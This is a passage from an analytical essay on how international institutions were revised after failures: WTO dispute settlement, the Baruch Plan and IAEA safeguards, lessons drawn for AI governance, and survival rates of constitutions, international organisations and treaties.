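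Under the GATT rules of the early 1980s, this objection would have held up the complaint for as long as the United States maintained it. Even if the United States had relented and the panel had found in Brazil's favour, the report would have had no legal force until the GATT Council adopted it by consensus, so the American delegate could have blocked it by objecting again. The delegate could also have blocked a request by Brazil for permission to retaliate. The OECD's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO* (1995) considers an outright veto unlikely, because every member had an interest in a working system, but adds that several years often passed before a government carried out a ruling.

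The Dispute Settlement Understanding of 1994 dropped GATT's requirement of a consensus for each of these steps, which now go ahead unless there is a consensus against them. If Brazil repeats its request, the members must create the panel unless everyone present, including Brazil, agrees not to. If Brazil wins, they must adopt the report within 60 days unless everyone agrees to reject it, and Brazil is unlikely to reject a ruling in its favor. The United States would then have a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months, and Brazil could retaliate if it did not.

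Governments could no longer block a bad ruling, so they created a seven-member Appellate Body to correct legal errors in panel reports. A losing government can still delay a report's adoption by appealing, because the report does not take effect until the Appellate Body has finished with it.

Governments used the new procedure eagerly. Hudec counts complaints against 98 government measures in the first 3.3 years, or about 30 a year, compared with 16 a year in the early 1990s. Part of the increase came from new agreements on services, intellectual property and other subjects, which gave governments more grounds for complaint.

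The table shows the main defect of each version and how long members took to put the next one into force.

| Version | Main defect | Fix | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman's rulings, 1948 | Authority rested on one person's prestige | Working parties | Months |
| Working parties, from 1948 | Both sides sat in judgment on their own case | Panels without the parties | About 4 years |
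| Panels, from 1952 | Unwritten procedure that relied on goodwill | The 1979 Understanding | 27 years |
| 1979 Understanding | Accused governments could prevent or delay a panel | The April 1989 improvements | Over 9 years |
| 1989 improvements | The loser could block the report | The 1994 Understanding | Under 6 years |
| 1994 Understanding, from 1995 | One member can stop the Appellate Body from working | None agreed | Almost 32 years so far |

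### A review that nobody had to finish

The negotiators of 1994 knew they were taking a risk, and they scheduled a review. Ministers were to complete it by January 1999, four years after the WTO's founding, and then decide whether to "continue, modify or terminate" the procedure.

They missed that deadline and an extension to July 1999. A ministerial conference in Seattle that December took no decision either. The review stalled until the Doha conference of November 2001, which set a new deadline of May 2003. Members missed that too, and then an extension to May 2004. When Zimmermann's book came out in 2006, the review had produced nothing.

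The 1989 trial also had a review, but its rules applied only until the end of the Uruguay Round. The 1994 rules stayed in force if members failed to decide, so any government that preferred the existing text could wait, as the permanent members of the Security Council could when the review of the UN Charter fell due in 1955.

Zimmermann traces much of the failure to cases that were already under way. The European Community had lost disputes over bananas and hormone-treated beef and was struggling to comply. It wanted any retaliation to wait for a ruling on whether a government had complied. The United States, which had won those cases, called this a delaying tactic and wanted the option of "carousel" retaliation, in which the injured country keeps changing the list of goods it penalises. The American position shifted after the United States lost the case about the replacement tax law and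 faced a surge of complaints against its own import restrictions. It then joined Chile in proposing to let the two sides in a dispute delete findings from a report by mutual agreement.

Rich and developing countries also disagreed over whether to open proceedings to the public. The United States and some other industrial countries wanted to do so, partly to placate critics at home, while India, Mexico, Egypt and Malaysia were opposed. Smaller trading countries tried to rescue a package of uncontroversial technical improvements, but could not succeed while the larger disagreements remained.

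Compromise was harder because members had agreed to finish the review before the wider Doha negotiations, so a government could not exchange a concession on procedure for one on farm subsidies, for example. The 1991 agreement had depended on such an exchange, in which the United States restrained its use of Section 301 and others gave up the veto. Zimmermann also attributes the failure partly to general satisfaction with the existing rules.

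### The loss of the Appellate Body

The 1994 Understanding made the adoption of rulings almost automatic, but members still had to appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States used this rule to block new appointments and reappointments. An appeal needs three judges, but only one remained after two terms ended in December 2019.

A government that loses before a panel can once again block the ruling, as it could under GATT, by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". If Brazil gets its panel and wins, the United States could block the ruling this way. The United States has also resumed using Section 301, and it imposed both duties on Brazil after investigations under that law.

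The United States complains that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It does not accept that the Appellate Body should operate fully while members are still discussing reform. On 24 November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd time the group had made this proposal, and the United States again refused.

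Some members have found a partial substitute. The Understanding already allowed two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration, and in 2020 a group of members agreed to use arbitration in place of appeals among themselves, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Setting up the arrangement took only months because they did not have to amend anything or obtain American consent. It covers only the members who join, and the United States has not. Other governments negotiate after the panel has reported. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked members to postpone considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles so that they can look for a settlement.

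### The reform talks

Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, follows the current reform talks from June 2022, when ministers in Geneva set 2024 as the deadline for reforming dispute settlement. The diplomat coordinating the talks, Marco Molina of Guatemala, reportedly lost his post in February 2024. A successor took over in May, and members missed the deadline that December. Members reportedly moved closer only on giving developing countries better access to the procedure, and they still had differences on that.

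Ministers met again in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, in late March 2026. They spent a day discussing reform without a meaningful result. They also failed to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which was almost the only decision of substance before them, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). Cameroon's trade minister, who chaired the conference, said they had run out of time. Six months later, his government said that at this conference and the three before it, most ministers had gone home after about two days, before they were due to make decisions.

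Since the summer, ambassadors have been discussing reform under four headings: decision-making, foundational issues such as non-discrimination, development, and fair competition. The WTO (2026) reports that members see a clear shift towards more substantive discussion. But in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), Ungphakorn observes that members are still debating how best to discuss reform after several years of talks, and he quotes an expert who called the ambassadors' latest reports "soul destroying reading". In the separate talks on dispute settlement, members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the system's history. In October the United States objected to the chair summarising members' views.

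Members who want to go ahead without the others also meet resistance. One group has concluded an agreement on electronic commerce. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting the deposit of that agreement, while the European Union defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). At the end of November Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

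### Binding rules or politics?

Members adopted the 1979 and 1989 changes to the procedure by consensus, and they would also need a consensus to amend the 1994 Understanding. But after 1994 a mistake could do much more harm. Under GATT, a government could accept a new procedure knowing that it could still block a ruling it could not accept. Once it lost that protection, it had more reason to fight over every clause. It could also see which pending cases a clause would help it win or lose.

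Binding rulings also benefit some members, who then want to keep them. Zimmermann doubts that a proposal to let members reject particular findings by consensus would have much effect. Any controversial finding would probably suit at least one of the 148 members at the time, and that member could block the rejection, if only to bargain for something else.

Informal revision continued, but the judges now did much of it. Members had invented panels in the 1950s, whereas under the WTO the Appellate Body decided on its own how to treat written arguments from outside groups, despite harsh criticism from developing countries. Members who disliked such a decision could overturn it only by consensus. The American complaint about invented obligations is partly about this imbalance. But the United States has also helped to block the remedy by offering few proposals of its own, and the paper on dispute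 settlement reform that it circulated in July 2023 contained none.

Hudec's account supports a more political explanation. GATT's procedure succeeded in the 1980s despite a veto at every step, because governments wanted it to work, and Hudec warned in 1999 that stronger procedures would achieve little without stronger political will. The lapse of the 1960s also supports this explanation, since members abandoned a procedure that had served them well a few years earlier. Zimmermann finds that dispute settlement advanced when members agreed about the purpose of the trade rules and stalled when they did not. The present deadlock also extends to farm trade and electronic commerce, where the Appellate Body's powers are not the main issue.

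Politics is only part of the explanation. Members missed their first review deadlines while the United States was still trying to strengthen enforcement, some twenty years before the Appellate Body stopped working. As of 2026, many governments want to restore it. One member's objection is enough to stop them only because appointments require consensus. Some treaties avoid this problem by letting a large majority decide, and others by setting a date for their own replacement.

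A majority vote might have kept the Appellate Body staffed, but it would not have made the United States obey its rulings. Zimmermann warned in 2006 that an overly legalistic system could drive powerful members to settle their disputes elsewhere. Under GATT, a dissatisfied power could block the few rulings it most disliked and leave the procedure available to everyone else. The 1994 rules removed that option, so the United States turned to the one veto it still had, over the appointment of judges. Political conflict probably explains why it wanted to resist, but its resistance disabled appeals for every member because of how the rules were designed.

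## Nuclear control: a complete plan rejected, then inspections rebuilt after failure

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission met for the first time on 14 June 1946. Only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had about half a dozen. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority take over the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, and that no government be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Unlike GATT's members, who tightened their rules gradually over decades, Baruch wanted full control in place before a second country built a bomb, because he thought a violation would leave no time for debate.

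### What Baruch proposed

The plan grew out of a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had completed in March. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime bomb laboratory, was its main technical adviser. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee did not believe inspection alone could work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations may also be able to make material for bombs, so an inspector who finds one running learns little about its owner's intentions. But if only an international authority may run such plants, a plant run by anyone else is evidence of a violation.

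Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech in which Baruch set out the authority's powers. It would manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and own what those plants produced. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise a secret bomb project. Governments and companies could still run research reactors and, to some extent, generate power, but they would need a licence and have to let inspectors in.

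Baruch also wanted swift and certain penalties for acts such as seizing one of the authority's plants. He estimated that a country starting from scratch might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant could do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

Even this plan would have needed revision. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee thought it could hand out "denatured" material that nobody could use in a weapon, which is not technically possible. The plan also relied on controlling uranium ore, which experts then believed was rare. By the 1950s they knew it was more abundant, and Summerscales (2026) concludes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Baruch had foreseen some of this and wanted the line between dangerous and harmless activities constantly re-examined, so that the authority could move it as knowledge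 improved.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps favoured the United States. Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls the negotiations in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The authority would begin with a worldwide inventory of uranium, which would bring foreign staff into the Soviet Union early. The United States would hand over its know-how first, then its plants and fissile material, and finally its finished weapons. The handover could have taken years, and American factories could have kept making bombs for much of that time.

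Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said the Soviet government had two cards to play, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Secrecy also had a military use, since it hid Soviet factories from American bombers.

Soviet officials had no reason to expect fair treatment from the authority either, because the United States and its friends had a large majority in the United Nations. The veto protected the Soviet Union against that majority, and Soviet officials had made it a condition of joining. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative. All governments would renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States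 would therefore have disarmed first, with no international inspectors to check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

The commission voted on the American proposals on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and that observers expected Gromyko to oppose the plan in the Security Council, where he had a veto. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor six days earlier. The delegates went on talking until May 1948, when they reported a deadlock after more than 200 meetings. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

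### Could a gentler plan have passed?

Baruch could have dropped his demand about the veto without giving up much. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a country broke the agreement, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council did. But the Soviet government would still have objected to the inspectors and to the order of the steps.

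The Soviet Union made a milder proposal of its own in June 1947. Governments would keep their own nuclear plants, and an international commission would inspect them periodically, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the plan was a new concession. He later found it very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and thought that a universal treaty on those lines might have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. The Western experts opposed it because they had come to believe that nuclear energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the Americans had insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, and then decided it was not so important.

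The Soviet archives make the offer look less promising. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* follows the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but only after a Soviet scientist had warned that the delegation seemed to be against all verification. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

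Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to aim their bombs. Many American officials also wanted to keep the weapon and expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required not just better policymaking but very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. Stalin might have signed a less demanding treaty, but probably only one that let him go on building a bomb in secret.

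The failure closed off the option of verified disarmament, which comes close to lock-in. In 1946 the American stockpile was so small that the government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs from inspectors. By 1959 the world's stockpile exceeded 10,000, and Goldschmidt argues that nobody could now verify complete disarmament, because a country with thousands of weapons could easily conceal some. Later negotiators mostly tried to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

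### From single plants to whole countries

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. The United States would share some of its civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. Its inspectors could check what governments agreed to place under safeguards, but the agency would not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants.

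The agency's first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. New rules followed in 1965, and over the next three years the agency's governing board extended them to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel and plants that make fuel. These rules applied to individual facilities or shipments, usually because the supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale. A government could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another next door that they had no right to enter.

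The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, changed this for most of the world. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement for these comprehensive safeguards in 1971, and the first agreements took effect in 1972.

Under a comprehensive agreement, a government lists its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors check the government's accounts against their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. How often they visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

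Inspectors checked the plants that a country declared, so they could catch it diverting material from those plants but would not find a plant it had hidden. The agreements allowed "special inspections" at other places, but before 1991 the agency had never used them to look for a hidden plant. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had wanted inspectors to stay at agreed points in declared plants, partly to protect commercial secrets. The countries with nuclear weapons were exempt from the system.

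### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had one of the first comprehensive agreements, in force from February 1972. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began secretly trying to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel of Iraq's research reactors. They visited the buildings that held the declared fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site.

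One of Iraq's methods used electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The Americans had used it during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so foreign governments were not watching for it. Western intelligence services missed most of the programme too. When the air war over Kuwait began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

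Inspectors uncovered Iraq's enrichment programme because Iraq had lost the war. In April 1991 the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its weapons of mass destruction, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. An Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic equipment used for enrichment. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying it away from a military site near Fallujah, and photographed the convoy while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

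The ordinary safeguards had worked as designed, and in November 1990 inspectors had found all of Iraq's declared reactor fuel in place. But Iraqi officials admitted in 1995 that, after the invasion of Kuwait, they had planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel and make a bomb within months. The inspectors would probably have noticed the loss at a later visit, but perhaps too late to prevent a bomb.

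Iraq had been hiding its programme for most of a decade while a member in good standing. Estimates of how much longer it would have needed to build a bomb vary from about a year to several years.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board made some changes at once. In February 1992 it confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and it asked governments to report new plants when they decided to build them, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors in North Korea then took samples that did not match the country's account of its plutonium, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency now had a way to detect false declarations, but it could not force a government to admit inspectors.

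Wider changes needed new legal powers. On 15 May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign on top of its existing one. States that accept it must declare much more than nuclear material, including their uranium mines, fuel research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, exports of specialised equipment, every building on a nuclear site, and their plans for the next ten years.

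Inspectors can also go to more places. They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Under this rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door. Inspectors can also visit other declared locations to settle questions about a declaration, and take dust samples there or at other places they choose, because enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. The host government may shield commercial or military secrets, but it has to find another way to answer the inspectors' question.

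The table shows the main gap in each version and how long it took to bring the next one into force.

| Version | What inspectors checked | Main gap | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 rules | Small reactors placed under safeguards | Most of the nuclear industry | 4 years |
| 1965 rules | Plants and shipments placed under safeguards | Any plant a government kept out | About 7 years |
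| Comprehensive agreements, from 1972 | All declared nuclear material | Undeclared plants and material | Almost 26 years |
| Additional Protocol, from 1997 | Declared material, and signs of undeclared work | Governments may decline it | 29 years so far |

Most of the 26 years before the Additional Protocol had gone by when inspectors discovered Iraq's programme. Governments then needed six years to agree on a text, and adoption has taken much longer because each government must consent separately. The protocol took effect in the United States only in 2009. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, out of 191 with a safeguards agreement of some kind.

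Some of the states that inspectors would most like to examine have no additional protocol in force. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Iran had not accepted the protocol at that time. It signed in December 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily for about two years, then again under the 2015 nuclear deal. It stopped applying it in 2021 and never ratified it.

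A smaller correction has been just as slow. Countries with little or no nuclear material could sign a short agreement that suspended most of the usual checks. In 2005 the board decided the original wording was a weakness and approved a stricter version. According to the IAEA, 15 states still had the old version after 2024, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about their nuclear material.

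### Safeguards in 2026

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA draw broader conclusions about the countries that accept it. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2024 in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. In 61 others, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still looking for signs of undeclared work. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts another 47 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024, and four with neither.

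Iran is the most serious current problem. It had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since then, according to a European Union statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

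The IAEA's reports show how it lost access in Iran. On 2 February 2026, Iran responded to the agency's requests by saying that acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). Four days later, the agency asked again to examine an enrichment plant, having cancelled a visit there in June 2025. The agency stopped all verification under Iran's safeguards agreement after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington. American and Israeli forces struck Iran again between February and April.

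Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reported in June that, in the agency's view, Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that month that the conflict had harmed both nuclear safety and the safeguards regime (IAEA, 2026). War has also limited inspections in Ukraine. The EEAS says the agency could not confirm that all of Ukraine's nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2025, because conditions beyond the country's control kept inspectors from some of it.

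In 2026 inspectors know roughly how much of Iran's uranium is missing from their accounts, but they cannot go and look for it. Better rules for finding hidden plants would not solve this problem. Those rules address what went wrong in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors did not know there was anything to look for.

### How the regime survived its errors

Iraq's programme ran for years without producing a bomb. Enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large plants, rare skills and usually several years, so inspectors can overlook a project for a long time and still stop it before it succeeds. The work also leaves traces, including buildings, imported equipment and dust. But detection is far from automatic, as Iraq's programme came to light only after the country lost a war, and Iran's only after an opposition group revealed it.

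The number of countries able and willing to build a bomb has also stayed small. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. Safeguards helped, as did export controls, the cost of the weapons, and alliances under which the United States protected countries such as West Germany and Japan. Sharing civilian technology sometimes had the opposite effect. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons.

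When safeguards failed completely, other governments could fall back on deterrence. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but a country that used one would invite terrible retaliation. The failure was dangerous but recoverable, and the IAEA could keep inspecting other countries.

Luck is the hardest of these causes to measure. If Saddam Hussein had waited a few years before invading Kuwait, he might have had a bomb before anyone searched Tuwaitha. Deterrence also depended on luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under the same safeguards, his superiors could have received a different report and ordered an attack, so the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is weak evidence that the safeguards were good enough.

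### What researchers conclude about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most also stress its limits. They cite the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of tracking software that changes quickly and many people can copy.

The Baruch Plan is mainly a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that preserves another country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that radical proposals can briefly win official support after a shock, but some supporters will be cynical and others will soon change their minds. The history also suggests that an inspectorate needs its own experts. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee thought that an agency which only enforced rules would not know enough to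 recognise a threat, and Wasil and colleagues also want strong technical staff in any body that oversees AI.

Secrecy is more controversial. Some commentators want a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with tight control over information. But *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that when American journals stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Soviet spies later got into the American project anyway.

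The most serious objections to the analogy are that AI lacks the features that gave nuclear safeguards time to work. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. AI already has uses throughout the economy, so restricting it costs the economy more than restricting plutonium did. People also disagree about the danger of AI, while after Hiroshima everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. And unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone once somebody publishes or steals them.

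Several researchers reply that inspectors could count chips instead of software. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks this could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided governments prepare the methods early. However, chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium. Even an inspector who finds every chip may learn little about a model that somebody has already trained and copied. Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show in advance which nuclear methods would fail.

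Governments may also have less reason to want an agreement on AI than they had on nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both an interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else. By then extra bombs added little to their security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so rivals may never be content to stop.

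## How often first attempts fail: evidence from large samples

Governments replaced the League of Nations with the United Nations, tightened GATT's procedures for decades, and rebuilt nuclear inspections after Iraq had deceived the inspectors. People study such cases largely because something important came after the failure, so these histories are limited evidence that durable institutions succeed through repeated failure.

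Survivorship bias means judging a process only by the cases that came through it. Suppose a magazine interviews twenty successful restaurant owners and learns that fifteen of them once went bankrupt. To conclude that bankruptcy helps, it would also have to find the bankrupt owners who never opened another restaurant and the owners whose first restaurant did well. Histories of institutions likewise tend to leave out bodies that collapsed without a successor and those that worked too quietly to attract historians.

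Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count 37 national constitutions written between 1789 and 1814. Only the American and Norwegian ones are still in force. By the end of 1814, France had written its seventh.

### Constitutions

Constitutions are a useful comparison because, like treaties, they have no outside power to enforce them. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a constitution will end at each age and can include those still in force. They estimate that about 7 per cent of constitutions end before age two, half end by age 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

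Countries do not seem to have learned to write better constitutions from repeated failure. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2006, and Haiti and Venezuela 24 each. Worldwide, constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War but only 12 years since, and newer ones are more fragile even after accounting for coups, wars and other risks.

One reason is that politicians often replace a constitution for purposes other than correcting a mistake. Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power. In 1937, President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil declared the 1934 constitution void and issued another because the old one, working as intended, would have prevented his re-election in 1938.

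Constitutions that are easier to amend seem to last much longer. The researchers estimated how often each country would amend its constitution if its politics were average and only its amendment procedure differed, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that must agree. They did not use the actual number of amendments because the political conditions that produce amendments also affect whether a constitution survives. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions that let courts review laws also lasted longer, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

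Part of this gap arises because the researchers call a change an amendment if politicians follow the constitution's own procedure, and a replacement if they do not. South Korea has overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, so an easy procedure can mean that what would have been a replacement is counted as an amendment. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since most replacements do change more. Across 92 features, new constitutions correlate with their predecessors at 0.53, while amended ones correlate with their earlier versions at 0.98.

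A more serious problem is that the procedure may have little influence on how often people amend. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), by two of the same researchers, finds that a country's "amendment culture", or habit of amending, predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does. In their analysis of 790 constitutions, the procedural variables were never statistically significant. If so, a drafter who lowered the required majority could not expect to raise a constitution's chances from 13 per cent to 70. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues that flexible rules are necessary for change but do not guarantee it.

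*Replacing and Amending Constitutions* finds that Latin American countries tend to replace constitutions when crises are frequent, when politicians cannot amend or reinterpret the text, or when the constitution concentrates power. *A Constitution I Am Used To?* (2024) identifies four pathways by which democracies in the region have kept their constitutions, and emphasizes the number of rights those constitutions contain.

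Even when amendment keeps a constitution in force, it may not improve it. Between 1994 and 2004, presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for re-election. These amendments kept the constitutions in force by removing a limit on presidential power.

### International organisations

Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 intergovernmental organisations that had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. The final share will be higher, since some of the survivors were only ten years old. About half of the 218 had lasted less than twenty years.

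The table shows how 211 of the 218 ended.

| How it ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | League of Nations, 1946 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| It faded into inactivity | 48 | Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |
| It merged with or joined another body | 40 | Two European space organisations, 1975 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

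Only 28 per cent of the dead organisations handed their work to a formal successor, as the League did. Another 18 per cent merged with or joined another body. About half had no formal successor, although some had an informal one. The African conference, for example, faded away after governments founded the Organisation of African Unity.

An organisation's field affected its chance of being replaced. Governments often replaced technical and scientific bodies in peacetime, apparently because they still wanted the service but could not reform the organisation that provided it. Security organisations mostly ended in geopolitical upheavals, and governments tended not to replace them. The UN's replacement of the League is therefore unusual, and a poor guide to what happens when a security organisation fails.

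An organisation's death does not always mean that it failed. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, kept the lower river open to shipping for more than seventy years. It had its own ships, police and courts, and its members considered it indispensable, but it counts as dead because it ended in 1939. By contrast, a conference on technical standards for European railways formally survived the First World War, but France and Germany fought for control of it and it achieved almost nothing between 1914 and its dissolution in 1938. The political scientist Julia Gray finds that only about half of international economic organisations are functioning. The rest are either dead or what she calls "zombies", which exist in name but do very little.

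The failure rate is also much lower among well-known organisations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. A new global body with wide support might therefore be more likely to survive than the overall figure suggests, though an organisation may become major partly by surviving.

The First World War offers a rough estimate of how first attempts fare when a decisive test comes, which none of these totals shows. Of the 47 intergovernmental organisations that existed on the eve of the war, 16 ended during it or in the following decade. Most of the 47 had never been through anything comparable. Global organisations did much better than European ones, and technical bodies did better than those concerned with security or trade. A postal union, for example, could resume its work after the war much as before, while a security body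 had to deal with the conflict itself.

*What Kills International Organizations?* also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Good internal rules may not save an organisation if a war destroys its members' reasons for cooperating. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. Losing one powerful member is less dangerous than it sounds, since the paper also finds that many dominant regional powers come back, often after the organisation has reformed.

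### Treaties

A treaty can stay in force for decades without changing anything. The lawyer Steven Hoffman led a ten-year review, published in 2022, of whether treaties achieve their intended effects. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, of which about 82 had enough detail to be combined in a meta-analysis. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* puts the number of treaties analysed at 53.

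The team found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

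These results depend on comparing countries that chose to join a treaty with countries that had not joined, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method, and cites an earlier analysis in which the convention slightly improved measles vaccination. A treaty may also have had effects that nobody has studied well, even if studies have found none.

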